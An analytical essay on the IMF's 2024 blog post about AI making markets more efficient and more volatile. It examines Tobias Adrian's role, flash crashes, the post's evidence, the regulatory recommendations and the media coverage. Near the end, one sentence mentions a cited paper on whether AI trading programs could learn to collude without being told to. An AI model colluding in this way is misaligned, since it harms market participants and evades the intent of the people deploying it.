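# The IMF's 2024 blog post on AI making markets more efficient and more volatile, and Tobias Adrian's part in the argument

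## Who wrote the post, and what Tobias Adrian had said before it

*Artificial Intelligence Can Make Markets More Efficient—and More Volatile* is a blog post published on 15 October 2024 by the International Monetary Fund (IMF), an organisation of governments that monitors the world's monetary system and lends to countries in difficulty. Nassira Abbas, Charles Cohen, Dirk Jan Grolleman and Benjamin Mosk, all IMF staff, signed it. They argued that trading driven by artificial intelligence (AI) could make markets faster and more efficient, but could also bring higher trading volumes and, in times of stress, greater volatility (wider and quicker swings in prices). The post summarises, for general readers, Chapter 3 of the October 2024 *Global Financial Stability Report*, the IMF's twice-yearly assessment of risks to the world's financial system.

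Tobias Adrian did not sign the post. He was then the IMF's Financial Counsellor and director of its Monetary and Capital Markets Department, whose staff wrote the chapter. The preface to the IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report* (2024) describes the department's analysis as "under the general direction of Tobias Adrian" and lists Abbas, Grolleman and Mosk as the chapter's co-leads. The chapter's credits add eight more authors and name Cohen and a colleague, Jason Wu, as overseers, but do not include Adrian. He signed the report's foreword, which mentions AI only in passing.

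He also spoke for the chapter in public. The Institute of International Finance (IIF), a financial industry association, hosted its launch and listed Adrian and Cohen as speakers. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, Adrian called it "our chapter". So it is fair to connect him with the argument, but not to attribute the post's sentences to him. He later published an AI post under his own name, *The IMF says stronger oversight, better data, and deeper coordination are needed*, in July 2026.

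The web page for the IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report, October 2024* (2024) lists a "Blog by IMF Financial Counsellor Tobias Adrian" a few lines above the link to the AI post, so readers could confuse the two. The label almost certainly refers to the IMF's *Global Financial Fragilities Mount Despite Rate Cuts and Buoyant Markets* (2024), which came out on 22 October, a week after the AI post. A New Zealand news site reprinted it with its byline, as Adrian, Malik and Wu's *Increased investor risk-taking could fuel vulnerabilities, warns the IMF*. The piece covers Chapter 1 of the report, on high asset prices, debt and borrowing by financial firms, and mentions AI only in a closing note that directs readers to the AI post.

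### How algorithmic trading works, and how it fails

In algorithmic trading, a computer program decides or carries out orders. According to the CFTC (Commodity Futures Trading Commission), the US regulator of futures markets, the trader usually sets each order's parameters in advance, such as its time, price and quantity, and the program sends the orders to electronic platforms, often with no human intervention. One common use is breaking up a big order. A pension fund selling a million shares at once would push the price down, so its program sells them in many small pieces to try to get a good average price.

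Another use is market making, a staple of high-frequency trading, which is the fastest form of algorithmic trading. A market maker stands ready to buy a share at, say, $99.98 and sell it at $100.02, and earns the four cents between. When news arrives, somebody may trade at the old quote before the market maker can change it. A person needs a wide gap between the two prices to cover that risk. A program that revises its quotes within a fraction of a second can offer a narrower gap, and competition from rival programs narrows it further. This makes trading cheaper for everyone else and usually improves liquidity, which is how easily people can buy or sell an asset in quantity without moving its price much. Speed also helps price discovery, the process by which prices come to reflect what traders know. If a fund that tracks an index has risen and the shares inside it have not, a program will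 buy the shares almost at once.

According to the IMF, algorithms account for about 70 percent of US share trading and more than half of US futures trading. IMF staff reviewed the research for the chapter and concluded that algorithmic trading has mostly made markets more liquid and prices more informative, but has also increased short-term volatility. They also examined 235 US stocks from 2007 to 2024 and found that sudden jumps in a single share's price, unconnected with the wider market, had become rarer. That is consistent with the view that algorithmic trading has mostly helped markets, but doesn't prove it, because much else changed in markets over those years.

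The trouble comes largely from the programs' safety rules. Firms often set their algorithms to cut positions or switch off when prices swing violently or move in a way the program has not met before. This is prudent for each firm, but if many do it at once, buyers disappear just when sellers need them, prices fall further, and the fall triggers more of the safety rules. IMF staff found some evidence of this in US share markets. High-frequency traders place and cancel orders constantly, so the ratio of cancellations to completed trades is a rough sign of their presence, and that ratio drops sharply when expected volatility is high.

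The standard example is the flash crash of 6 May 2010. A flash crash is a very fast, deep fall in prices that largely reverses within minutes. Markets were already under stress on 6 May when a large trader set a program to sell E-Minis, which are futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index. The program paced its sales by trading volume, regardless of price or time, and finished in 20 minutes. For an earlier sale of similar size, the same trader had combined manual orders with programs that took price and time into account, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours.

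High-frequency traders at first absorbed some of the selling, then began passing contracts to one another. According to official figures in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, these firms traded over 27,000 contracts in the 14 seconds after 2:45:13 p.m., about 49 percent of all volume, but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. Over roughly the same seconds, the index fell another 1.7 percent. Orders to buy the future had shrunk from $6 billion at the start of the day to $58 million. The rapid trading between these firms may itself have done harm, because a program that sells in proportion to volume sells faster when volume rises, even if the same contracts are being traded repeatedly.

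How much blame the fast traders deserve is disputable. In a June 2010 survey, over 80 percent of US retail financial advisers named overreliance on computers and high-frequency trading as the main contributors to that day's volatility. But *The Flash Crash*, a study that used audit-trail data on E-Mini trades, found that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash. They traded as they had on the three days before, with small inventories and high volume, and as usual they took more liquidity than they provided. The study attributed the crash to a large, short-lived imbalance between investors who wanted to sell and investors who wanted to buy, which other traders filled only at a steep discount. The advisers' complaint could still be partly right, because the fast traders were never going to hold enough inventory to stop the fall, and their heavy trading made it look easier to sell in bulk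 than it was.

### Adrian's speech in Shanghai

In *Artificial Intelligence and its Impact on Financial Markets and Financial Stability*, a speech to the Bund Summit in Shanghai on 6 September 2024, Adrian (2024) sorted the effects of AI on markets into three areas. The first was efficiency. Generative AI, which produces text, code or images, speeds up work that firms already do in back-office processing, dealing with customers, research and building models. Adrian expected finance to adopt these tools quickly because it depends on processing data.

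His second area was evolutionary improvement. Leading investment firms had used machine learning for at least ten years, and by his account it already played a significant part in the automated trading of the most liquid markets. The new development was the large language model, an AI model trained on large amounts of text that can read and write it. An investor's program can use one to extract information from a company's earnings release, or from the long contract that sets out a bond's terms, and pass it to an existing trading model. Adrian thought this would improve price discovery and help quantitative investors enter less liquid markets such as corporate and emerging-market debt. More traders there should mean more liquidity, and also the stability problems that come with it.

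The third area, revolutionary transformation, meant autonomous AI systems that devise and carry out trades without human oversight. Adrian said this "still seems far off". Market participants were uncomfortable with it and wanted human oversight for reasons of regulation, risk management, liability and ethics. None of those reasons is technical, so his forecast rested heavily on firms' reluctance, which can fade faster than a technical obstacle. He did add that the area was moving quickly. In the Wharton interview, he explained some of the reluctance by saying that a risk manager can read the code of a traditional trading program to see how it works, but cannot trace a generative model's decision in the same way.

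On financial stability, Adrian began with the benefits. In the past, he argued, new technology had made prices more informative and markets deeper, and when markets came under stress it had often reduced volatility. He thought AI would probably continue the pattern. The claim about volatility is the most contestable in the speech. The research his own staff reviewed suggests that algorithmic trading increases short-term volatility. In the market for US government bonds, it suggests that such trading makes liquidity much better overall but may cause rare, extreme episodes in which liquidity vanishes. Adrian may well be right that technology has often dampened volatility, but financial stability reports are meant to examine the exceptions, and he went on to cite three, including the crash of May 2010.

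Another was the "flash rally" of 15 October 2014 in US Treasuries, the government's bonds. Bond prices shot up and fell back within minutes, so yields, which move the opposite way, plunged and recovered. Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog, put the day's trading range for the ten-year note at 37 basis points, or 0.37 of a percentage point. That was highly unusual, and the only notable news, a somewhat weak report on retail sales, had come out an hour earlier. According to Treasury & Risk's *Banks Called Out for Treasuries Volatility* (2015), the official inquiry faulted both banks and high-frequency firms. Banks all but withdrew from the market for six minutes, offering few prices or none, and high-frequency firms made matters worse by often being on both sides of the same trade.

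Adrian's most recent example in his Shanghai speech was from a month earlier, 5 August 2024, when share prices fell steeply in the United States and Japan. The Nikkei index lost 12 percent, its largest one-day move since 1987. Adrian said that sophisticated hedge funds had reportedly amplified the turmoil by all acting at once when their algorithms spotted a clear downward trend and volatility jumped. In October, Adrian and colleagues gave a fuller account. The Bank of Japan had raised its interest rate, US jobs figures were weak, and the yen strengthened. That hurt investors in the "carry trade", who had borrowed cheaply in yen to buy assets elsewhere, and they sold. The rise in volatility then triggered risk limits at hedge funds and other investors, who sold more. They did not mention algorithms in this account. The episode is good evidence that shared selling rules can deepen a fall,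 but it provides little evidence about AI, since a risk limit can be a fixed number that needs no AI to enforce it.

Adrian feared that AI would strengthen these old channels, above all leverage, which is trading with borrowed money. Brokers and clearing houses protect themselves by demanding margin, collateral that a trader must post against possible losses. Suppose the margin is 5 percent of a position. If the price falls 8 percent over a day, there is time to demand more collateral on the way down, but if it falls that far in two minutes, the loss uses up the collateral before anyone can ask for more. Adrian therefore wanted authorities to review leverage and margin, circuit breakers (rules that halt or slow trading after a large price move), and the resilience of central counterparties, the clearing houses that stand between buyer and seller and bear the risk that either defaults. He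 saw some grounds for optimism, because he thought the new circuit breakers and disclosure rules that followed earlier flash events had made markets work better.

Nonbank financial firms, such as hedge funds and proprietary trading firms, can adopt AI without intrusive supervision, and Adrian also warned that regulators might not know who these firms were, how they funded themselves or what they were doing. He worried that a serious outage at one of the handful of outside companies supplying critical AI services could disrupt trading at many firms at once. He mentioned deepfakes and cyberattacks, and urged supervisors to invest in their own AI tools to spot fraud.

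The post, published less than six weeks later, repeats much of this. Abbas and colleagues also start with decades of quantitative trading and the crash of May 2010, expect markets to speed up as machines read text, and worry about investment moving to nonbanks. They name the same margin requirements, circuit breakers and central counterparties. They are a little more specific than Adrian about autonomy. The market participants they surveyed expected sophisticated AI to play a greater part in trading decisions within three to five years, but still with a "human in the loop", especially for large allocations of capital.

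The post leaves out what Adrian had said about October 2014, August 2024 and leverage, as well as his claim that technology has often calmed markets under stress. It addresses his concern about a few dominant AI suppliers only indirectly, by recommending that firms map what their models depend on. The four staff members instead offered data on patents, investment funds and how share prices react to Federal Reserve minutes.

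The overlap probably comes from shared drafts. Adrian told the Bund Summit that a chapter on AI was coming. That chapter used his division into "evolutionary" and "revolutionary" uses and described autonomous trading in nearly the same words as his speech. It is impossible to tell from the texts which phrases began with Adrian and which with his staff.

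## The post's argument and the evidence behind it

The whole argument rests on AI's ability to process large amounts of data and text almost instantly, as Abbas and colleagues note, so that traders can act on the result. In calm markets this is mostly good. Suppose a company publishes its annual report at 8 a.m., with bad news in a footnote on page 140. If human analysts find the footnote at noon, everyone who buys the shares before then pays too much. If a trading program finds it in seconds and sells at once, the price will be roughly right by 8:01. Liquidity should improve too, since market makers who read the news faster can quote a narrower gap between their buying and selling prices.

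Under stress, the same speed lets everyone sell at once. The post's case for greater volatility depends on trading programs reaching the same conclusion at such times, since fast sellers can find fast buyers if the programs disagree. People the IMF consulted worried that firms would build strategies on the same open-source models and train them on similar data from the same vendors. IMF staff thought AI might make strategies more varied in normal times, as models find new opportunities, but that a shock could send them all towards safe assets together.

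Borrowing makes this much worse. Suppose a hedge fund holds shares worth 100 and owes 80. Its equity, the part that belongs to its investors, is 20, and its leverage (assets divided by equity) is 5. If share prices fall 4 percent, the shares are worth 96 and the debt is still 80, so equity drops to 16 and leverage rises to 6. To get back to 5, the fund must cut its holdings to 80 by selling 16, four times its loss, and using the money to repay debt. If this and similar sales push prices down another 1 percent, the fund loses 0.8 on its remaining shares and has to sell a further 3.2.

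This spiral can happen without AI. Tobias Adrian and the economist Hyun Song Shin worked through the same arithmetic long before the current AI boom. In *Liquidity and Leverage* (2007), they found that Wall Street's investment banks reduced their leverage when their assets shrank, so they sold even more than they would have to keep leverage fixed, as the fund in my example does. The spiral also requires a market that isn't perfectly liquid, so that sales depress prices. AI could speed up the spiral and bring more funds into it at the same time, leaving bargain hunters less time to step in.

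The chapter describes another link between efficiency and volatility that the post omits. IMF staff suggest that as algorithms compete away easy profits, traders may borrow more to earn the same return. If the fund had started with leverage of 10 instead of 5, the same 4 percent fall would have forced it to sell 36. By this reasoning, efficiency in calm markets helps cause the later sell-off. This mechanism is plausible, but the chapter has no data on whether AI-driven traders borrow more.

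The post's separate concern about nonbanks is that supervisors would lose sight of much of the borrowing and the models behind trading if it moved from banks to hedge funds. A bank may have to satisfy its supervisor before it trades with a model nobody can explain, and it often has old computer systems to contend with, while a hedge fund is usually freer to go ahead. IMF staff add that AI may build portfolios across many markets and countries, and that some risks may come from interactions between models, which inspecting a single firm would not reveal.

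Nonbanks hold over half of the world's financial assets, and trading has been moving to them since the global financial crisis, well before generative AI. Abbas and colleagues expect AI to move more trading to nonbanks, which is a reasonable inference, though they don't measure any shift caused by AI.

### Patents, job adverts and interviews

Abbas and colleagues first cited patents as evidence that AI trading is on its way. They reported that the share of algorithmic-trading patent applications with AI content rose from 19 percent in 2017 to over 50 percent in every year since 2020. Patents are sensible evidence to use because companies often file years before they have a working product.

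The percentages are based on small numbers of applications, however. The scale on the IMF's chart stops at 80 applications a year, and an invention filed in two countries can count twice. Some applications never lead to a patent or a product. A trading firm may also prefer to keep a very profitable method secret, since patent applications become public.

The post dates the rise from the appearance of large language models in 2017, but IMF staff counted any patent application that used the vocabulary of AI or machine learning. Their definition of machine learning includes decision trees and clustering, which are far older than language models. Some of the increase may therefore reflect older methods, or just a fashion for mentioning AI. The patents do show that inventors working on automated trading became much more interested in describing their work in these terms.

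The chapter's figures on job adverts, which the post leaves out, suggest slower change, with no clear surge. On average, 4.5 percent of each month's adverts for traders, portfolio managers and similar jobs included AI terms in 2019. The share peaked at 6.6 percent in 2022 and fell to 4.9 percent in 2023. This is also an imperfect measure, since a bank can hire an AI engineer without calling the job "trader".

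The other forward-looking evidence came from outreach by IMF staff, who held many meetings, received detailed responses from 27 organisations and specialists working directly with AI, and consulted 10 capital-market supervisors. The post calls this outreach "extensive" but does not give the numbers. Twenty-seven well-placed respondents can tell the IMF a good deal about what leading firms are planning, but not how common those plans are across the industry. Firms also have little to gain from telling the IMF that they intend to let AI trade without supervision.

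The practitioners all expected a human to stay in the loop for the next few years, but this is little reassurance. They were thinking mainly of large capital allocation decisions, and a person who approves a fund's overall strategy doesn't check each order it sends. They also expected high-frequency, AI-driven trading to become more common, and that is where a person is least able to intervene in time. They named herding (many traders making the same trades at once) among the main risks, which is evidence of what they fear rather than of what their models do.

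### What the AI-driven funds show

The post's evidence on actual trading comes from exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which are funds whose shares trade on an exchange. In an AI-driven ETF, AI chooses and adjusts the holdings. Abbas and colleagues found that these funds replaced their holdings about once a month, while a typical actively managed share ETF took much longer than a year. Mosk and Singh, who co-wrote the chapter, later reported in a slide presentation, *Advances in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that the AI funds' turnover was more than 50 times that of other active ETFs.

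However, the AI-driven ETFs together held less than $1 billion. The post describes them as small, but only the chapter gives the figure, which is under 0.003 percent of the value of the US share market. Funds this small can replace all their holdings each month without much effect on prices, whereas a $100 billion fund's orders would move prices against it. So the turnover of these funds is a poor guide to how AI would trade if it managed a large part of the market.

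It is not clear that AI funds in general trade more. A footnote in the chapter cites a study by Rui Chen and Jinjuan Ren that found lower turnover at AI-powered mutual funds than at human-managed ones. In *Man versus machine*, a summary of the study, Swedroe (2022) reports that the 15 AI-powered funds had turnover of 31 percent between November 2017 and December 2019, against 72 percent for human-managed funds. Lower trading costs helped the AI-powered funds outperform the human-managed ones. The post doesn't mention this evidence, which points the opposite way from the ETF figures.

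Both findings could easily be right. The sample of mutual funds is also small and ends before the pandemic. *Active Machine-Learning-Based Trading and Mutual Fund Performance* (2025) refers to the "inherently high turnover" of machine-learning strategies, which supports the IMF's side. I suspect the amount of trading depends mainly on what a manager asks the model to predict. A fund whose model predicts next week's prices will have to trade often, but a fund that uses a model to find undervalued companies can hold them for years.

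More trading does not always mean more liquidity, although Abbas and colleagues suggest that widespread use of such strategies could make markets deeper. A fund that replaces its holdings every month needs other people to trade with and may use up as much liquidity as it provides. During the flash crash of 2010, for example, buyers were scarce despite enormous trading volume.

Abbas and colleagues also wrote in the post that "several" AI-driven ETFs traded more during the market turmoil of March 2020, and that this suggested a potential for more "herd-like selling". The chapter shows the increase for three sample funds. Its chart plots their gross turnover, which adds purchases and sales together, so it cannot show whether the funds were net sellers or sold the same shares. It also has no human-managed funds for comparison, and many human managers must have traded more that month too. IMF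 staff were more careful in the chapter, where they called this "some evidence" of procyclical trading, which rises and falls with market conditions and can amplify them.

Researchers have since tested herding more directly but haven't settled the question. Leung, Wong and Lu (2025), in *Implications of AI Usage for Financial Stability*, found that AI-driven funds traded somewhat more alike than other funds, but that under stress some types bought risky assets while others sold. Chen, Sialm and Xu (2026), in *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management*, found that the returns of AI hedge funds moved together less than those of their peers. An August 2025 draft of the paper had reported the opposite.

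### How fast prices react to the Federal Reserve

As evidence for the claim that AI makes prices react faster, the IMF looked at the minutes of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate meetings. These are long and intricate, so a program that reads quickly should have an advantage. IMF staff divided the S&P 500's movement in the first seconds after each release by its movement after 15 minutes.

Suppose the index stands at 5,000 when the minutes come out, at 5,004 after 15 seconds and at 5,020 after 15 minutes. The ratio of the early movement to the later one is 4 to 20, or 0.2. If the index had first fallen to 4,996, the ratio would be −0.2 because the first reaction was in the wrong direction. Abbas and colleagues reported that before 2017 the movement at 15 seconds seemed unrelated to the movement at 15 minutes, and that since then the two have more often been in the same direction.

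This is the most interesting evidence in the post, and also the thinnest. IMF staff included a release only if the index had moved more than 0.2 percent after 15 minutes, or 10 points in my example. They needed a rule like this because dividing by a tiny movement produces extreme ratios, but it left them with only 15 releases on each side of the dividing line. For comparison, *Reading the Room with AI* (2026) counts 167 scheduled Fed meetings from 2005 to 2025, with minutes following three weeks after each. With only 15 releases in each group, chance can have a large effect. A fair coin tossed 15 times comes up heads 10 times or more in about 15 percent of trials. The chapter gives the median and the middle half of the ratios in each group, but no test of whether the difference between the groups could be luck.

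The dividing line is a problem. IMF staff placed it at the 2017 publication of the paper that introduced the transformer, the design underlying large language models, but traders could not widely use such models until years later. *Generative AI and Asset Management* documents a sharp rise in hedge funds' use of generative AI after ChatGPT launched in 2022. Many of the releases in the "after" group could therefore come from years when few traders had a capable language model to read the minutes.

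Any of several other changes after 2017 could have produced the same pattern without a language model. Trading systems got faster, and older kinds of text-reading software improved. The pandemic and the steep rate rises of 2022 may also have made the Fed's direction easier to guess from a few phrases.

I also doubt that the measure can separate efficiency from herding, because it treats the price after 15 minutes as the correct one. If fast programs all traded in the same direction on a misleading phrase, and others followed them for a quarter of an hour, the ratio would look just as good as if the programs had interpreted the minutes correctly. A window of a day or a week would help show whether the early movement lasted.

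The post says only that faster reactions "may already be happening", and Mosk and Singh later called the result "preliminary evidence". The early reaction to Fed minutes may have become more accurate since 2017, but the evidence doesn't show that language models were the reason.

Faster reactions would also be only one kind of efficiency. Huang and You (2026) argue that AI may draw fund managers' attention towards short-term signals. Share prices would then reflect the next few earnings reports better and a company's long-term prospects worse. Companies use share prices as a guide when they invest, so this could lead to worse investment decisions even if every price responded to news within a second.

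### What the chapter says about stress

Abbas and colleagues did tell readers that investors were using the newest AI only in limited ways. But they left out the chapter's conclusion that the risks to financial stability from AI in capital markets currently "appear contained", as well as its data on how markets behave under stress, some of which is reassuring.

The decline in sudden price jumps is the reassuring part of the evidence. IMF staff split share prices into five-minute movements and counted a movement as a jump if it exceeded a threshold adjusted for the time of day and that day's volatility. According to the IMF's *Identifying Idiosyncratic Jumps in Stock Returns*, an online annex to the chapter, jumps fell from about 0.9 percent of movements in 2007 to 0.5 percent in 2024. To find jumps that belonged to a single company, staff removed those that coincided with a jump in a large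 fund tracking the S&P 500. The remaining jumps were more common when a share was hard to trade, which fits the idea that algorithms reduced them by improving liquidity.

This evidence is useful, but we can't learn much about crashes from it. A crash hits many shares at once, and the single-company measure is designed to exclude such events. The threshold for a jump also rises with volatility, so even a very large movement may not count on a very bad day. On 12 March 2020 (Black Thursday), the method found only two jumps in the S&P 500 fund. Individual share prices could have become smoother on ordinary days without the market as a whole becoming any safer.

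The evidence on liquidity is less reassuring. IMF staff took the drop in the ratio of cancelled orders to completed trades as a sign that high-frequency traders withdraw. But trading often surges in a panic, and more completed trades would lower the ratio even if nobody had left. A surge in trading can't explain, however, why hidden orders, which large investors use to avoid moving the price when liquidity is poor, rise relative to completed trades. Together, the two figures are decent evidence that liquidity thins under stress, though they cover algorithmic trading in general rather than AI specifically. The link to AI comes from the interviews, in which firms said their AI-driven strategies were subject to the same shutdown rules as older programs.

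A table in the chapter sets out opposite effects that AI could have on markets. Liquidity could worsen if AI spreads algorithmic trading to more markets and exposes them to the same sudden withdrawals. It could also improve, because AI-driven programs may cope with a wider range of conditions than older ones and keep trading when those would have switched off, making flash crashes less likely. Leverage could rise as profits get thinner, or AI could help firms manage their borrowing more promptly and safely. Closer links between markets could spread stress, or bring more investors and better prices to emerging markets. IMF staff called the overall effect on financial stability "highly uncertain".

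The post simplifies this uncertainty into the claim that AI helps in good times and may do harm in bad ones. It omits the possibility that AI could make markets steadier in a crisis, although the chapter gives that possibility as much space as the danger.

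## What the post asked of regulators, and how it was reported

Abbas and colleagues ended the post by recommending that authorities and exchanges consider whether their defences against flash crashes need changing. They also wanted nonbanks to identify themselves and disclose information about their AI, and financial institutions to map the data, models and infrastructure behind their own AI. The IMF can only advise the national authorities that have the power to impose these measures on markets. Each idea gets barely a sentence in the post, so most of the detail comes from the chapter.

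### Circuit breakers, margin and clearing houses

A circuit breaker pauses trading to give people time to react. Suppose an exchange halts trading for 15 minutes whenever an index falls 7 percent. During the halt, people can check whether any news justifies the fall, firms can restart programs that shut off automatically, and bargain hunters can raise money to buy. Even a very short pause may help. In the flash crash of May 2010, trading in E-Mini futures stopped automatically for five seconds, and prices steadied soon after it resumed.

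IMF staff thought exchanges might have to adjust their circuit breakers as markets change, but warned that badly designed ones can worsen volatility and interfere with price discovery. If traders see the index down 6 percent and expect a halt at 7, they may rush to sell before trading stops, which could trigger the halt. A halt in one market can also push selling into a related market that is still open, and AI programs that trade in many markets could move there very quickly. The chapter doesn't suggest specific thresholds.

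IMF staff suggested testing algorithms in controlled environments to see how they behave in extreme conditions. This should work well for finding a single faulty program, but it is much harder to simulate a crash in which hundreds of firms' programs, each working as intended, react to one another.

Margin, too, can add to the stress it is meant to protect against. Traders in futures post initial margin when they open a position, then pay variation margin in cash as losses occur. Suppose a fund holds futures worth $100 million and has posted initial margin of 5 percent, or $5 million. Prices fall 4 percent, so it owes $4 million in variation margin. If the clearing house reacts to the volatility by raising initial margin to 9 percent of the position, now worth $96 million, the fund owes another $3.64 million. It must then find $7.64 million in cash, perhaps within hours. If it doesn't have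 the cash, it must sell assets, which can start a spiral like the one that leverage causes.

One remedy is to require more margin in calm times. Had the fund posted 7 percent at the start, the increase to 9 percent would have required it to add $1.64 million instead of $3.64 million. But it would have had to keep an extra $2 million on deposit throughout, and market makers facing the same requirement might quote worse prices. IMF staff backed international work on initial margin in normal times, on how strongly clearing houses' margin models respond to volatility, and on preparing traders for large margin calls, but they did not propose a level for initial margin. Better preparation may be the cheapest of these, since a fund that can predict a margin call can keep cash ready for it.

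Abbas and colleagues also mentioned the resilience of central counterparties, without saying how to improve it. In a crisis, a clearing house is safest when it collects plenty of margin quickly, but its customers are then most likely to run short of cash. Faster price moves would worsen this conflict by giving the clearing house more reason to demand money early and its customers less time to raise it. The chapter recommends finding good practices for collecting variation margin and passing it on. Passing it on promptly matters because if a clearing house collects from the losers at 11 a.m. but pays the winners in the evening, the market is short of that cash for most of the day.

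### Identifying traders and mapping what they share

IMF staff proposed in the chapter that each large trader should have a single identifier and should give its broker information about its activities, which authorities could then monitor. A hedge fund that trades through five brokers can look like five medium-sized customers, and an identifier would let supervisors add up its trades. The staff cited a 2011 report by the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the global body for securities regulators, so the idea is much older than today's language models. Identifiers would help investigators reconstruct a crash, but they would help prevent one only if the data reached supervisors quickly and supervisors recognised a dangerous position.

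The request for "AI-relevant information" is vaguer, and neither the post nor the chapter defines the term. Asking firms only whether they use AI would be almost useless. According to a Dutch regulator cited in the chapter, trading firms on the Euronext exchange reported that 80 to 100 percent of their trading algorithms used machine learning, explicitly or implicitly. Regulators would learn more from asking how much money a model controls, what makes it stop trading, and whether a person can override it. Firms might well resist disclosing this for fear of exposing their strategies.

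The mapping exercise is meant to find weaknesses that no single firm can see. Three funds may have different strategies but use the same language model, buy the same news feed and rent computers from the same cloud company. Each fund knows only its own suppliers, so a supervisor needs all three maps to see the overlap. Existing rules require firms to consider the cumulative effects of their models, but IMF staff noted that the rules don't require a joint assessment of the data those models depend on. They added that a data set may not cover a complete financial cycle. If several funds trained their models on data from the same calm decade, none of the models would have been trained on data from a crisis.

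Such maps would probably be more useful for identifying shared outages than for predicting herding, because funds can ask the same language model different questions and trade in opposite directions, and models built separately from different data can still learn to sell when volatility jumps. To find out whether firms would sell together, supervisors would need to examine their trades or test how their models respond to the same shock.

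Abbas and colleagues said "financial institutions" would have to draw the maps, but the chapter's opening summary refers to "regulated entities". Read narrowly, that phrase could exempt some of the hedge funds and trading firms that most worry the IMF.

### What the post left out

The chapter also recommends a coordinated approach to the companies that supply critical AI services. IMF staff wanted authorities to make their rules for these suppliers compatible, and to define "critical" broadly enough to include AI models in common use. They compared the possible effects of a supplier failing to those of a clearing house failing. The post leaves this recommendation out, which seems a serious omission. A map might show a supervisor that 40 firms depend on one supplier, but it wouldn't give the supervisor any power over that supplier, which may not be a financial company and may serve firms in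 many countries.

The post also omits over-the-counter markets, in which traders deal directly with one another or through dealers instead of on an exchange. Most bonds trade this way. A stock exchange can use a circuit breaker to halt trading in a share, but a market made up of private deals has no equivalent. IMF staff therefore suggested other measures, including collecting and publishing more data on transactions, encouraging market makers to provide liquidity, and moving more trades into clearing houses. In a severe shock, central banks could lend to the banks that make markets. That could stop a collapse, though dealers who expect a rescue may take more risk beforehand. These measures matter to the argument because IMF staff expected AI to help algorithmic trading spread into corporate bonds, where circuit breakers would be least useful.

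The omission of cybersecurity is stranger, because Abbas and colleagues warned about cyberattacks and market manipulation in their opening paragraph. Their recommendations address neither, though the chapter recommends that authorities require protocols for preventing attacks on AI systems and recovering from them.

The post also doesn't mention the chapter's point that existing regulation addresses many of the risks, which might have reassured readers. Someone who read only the post could easily think that regulators had no relevant rules in place. The chapter's opening summary makes the point, but adds that important new and unforeseen developments may arise. The reasoning is that financial rules are mostly neutral about technology, so a firm is responsible for its trading system whether it wrote the code itself or bought an AI model. A separate two-page IMF summary of the chapter described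 many of the risks as "adequately addressed" and dropped the warning about unforeseen developments, so someone who read only that summary might wonder why regulators needed to do much.

### A "balanced" response

Abbas and colleagues ended by calling for close monitoring and a "balanced" regulatory response, so that firms could benefit from AI while authorities limited its risks. They did not call for a new law on AI, and the chapter's recommendations did not include one. This matched what most regulators were doing. IMF staff reviewed 26 authorities in large capital markets and found that supervisors had so far focused on clarifying existing standards and talking to firms, not on enforcement.

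The people the IMF consulted agreed that supervisors should offer guidelines and best practices rather than strict rules, because the technology was changing so quickly. This also suited the industry, and many of those consulted worked for firms that strict rules would have constrained. But their argument had merit, because detailed rules written around the models of 2024 would soon have been out of date.

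Guidance is less suited to the main danger the post describes, which comes from many firms following individually prudent rules at the same time. Voluntary disclosure is also weak, since the traders with most to hide are the least likely to volunteer. Abbas and colleagues seem to have recognised this, because they wrote of "requiring" nonbanks to identify themselves and said authorities should require the maps too. Their recommendations are therefore firmer than their closing paragraph suggests and than the industry wanted.

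Much of this agenda already existed, and the post applied it to AI. The plan for tracking large traders dated from 2011, and three international committees had set out the work on margin in 2022. This is mostly a strength, because better margin rules and better data on hedge funds would be worth having even if AI changed markets very little. But the post offers few ideas designed specifically for AI. The closest is the mapping of shared data and models, which extends an earlier principle for banks.

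### The launch and the press coverage

The IMF presented the chapter to the industry at an invitation-only event. The IIF listed Adrian and Cohen as speakers, along with Mike Demissie, who ran the AI Hub at the US bank BNY, and Itay Goldstein, a finance professor at the Wharton School. The chapter cites a paper Goldstein co-wrote on whether AI trading programs could learn to collude without being told to, a risk not mentioned in the post.

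Early coverage didn't always focus on volatility. On the day the chapter came out, Central Banking's *Liquid assets best placed to reap benefits of AI* (2024) led with the finding that AI could create most value in publicly traded assets that are easy to buy and sell. That is a fair summary of one part of the chapter, but it is much more positive than the post's title.

Two days later, McGeever (2024) presented the argument more gloomily in a Reuters column, *For markets, AI efficiency may bring volatility*. He repeated the patent figures and described the benefits at some length, but then emphasised herding and the sudden loss of liquidity. He also dropped some of the IMF's caution. The people the IMF consulted were worried about herding, but McGeever presented it as the IMF's own warning about dependence on a handful of AI providers, and added that this was probably already the case.

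McGeever also went beyond the evidence on liquidity. He said algorithmic traders withdraw under stress because many participants are on the same side of trades and have models that respond alike. That may be true, but the IMF's data on cancelled and hidden orders can't show it. He left out the chapter's judgement that the risks currently appeared contained.

The column omits the recommendations as well, and ends by arguing that investors and regulators have to accept the risks that come with AI. Someone who read only the column would not know that Abbas and colleagues wrote the post partly to say what regulators could do about those risks.

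The trade news site TelecomTalk covered the policy recommendations better. Its article, *AI Could Make Markets More Efficient Yet More Volatile*, kept those on circuit breakers, nonbanks and mapping, as well as the call for balance. But it made one recommendation stronger, reporting that authorities should enhance their defences against volatility, when Abbas and colleagues had asked them only to determine whether changes were needed. It also left out margin and central counterparties, perhaps because they are hard to explain in a short news story.

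The October newsletter of the Global Financial Markets Association, which represents large banks and other financial firms, gave a more reassuring account. It accurately quoted the chapter's line that existing frameworks address many of the risks. But GFMA (2024) left out the rest of the sentence, about new and unforeseen developments, and didn't list any of the recommendations, so the association's members could have concluded that little needed to change.

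Other outlets reprinted the post. CNBC Africa carried the full text, including the recommendations. A New Zealand news site ran it as an opinion piece by Abbas and colleagues, naming all four, though its headline attributed the argument to the IMF. The Algerian outlet AL24 News retitled it *The Dual Impact of AI Adoption on Financial Markets* and gave it the subtitle "Efficiency vs. Volatility". The subtitle suggests a choice between the two, whereas the original title says that AI can bring both.

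McGeever and TelecomTalk likewise credited the IMF and named neither the four authors nor Adrian. Xinhua's *IMF report highlights global financial fragilities despite rate cuts* (2024) correctly credited Adrian and his colleagues with the other IMF post, a week later.

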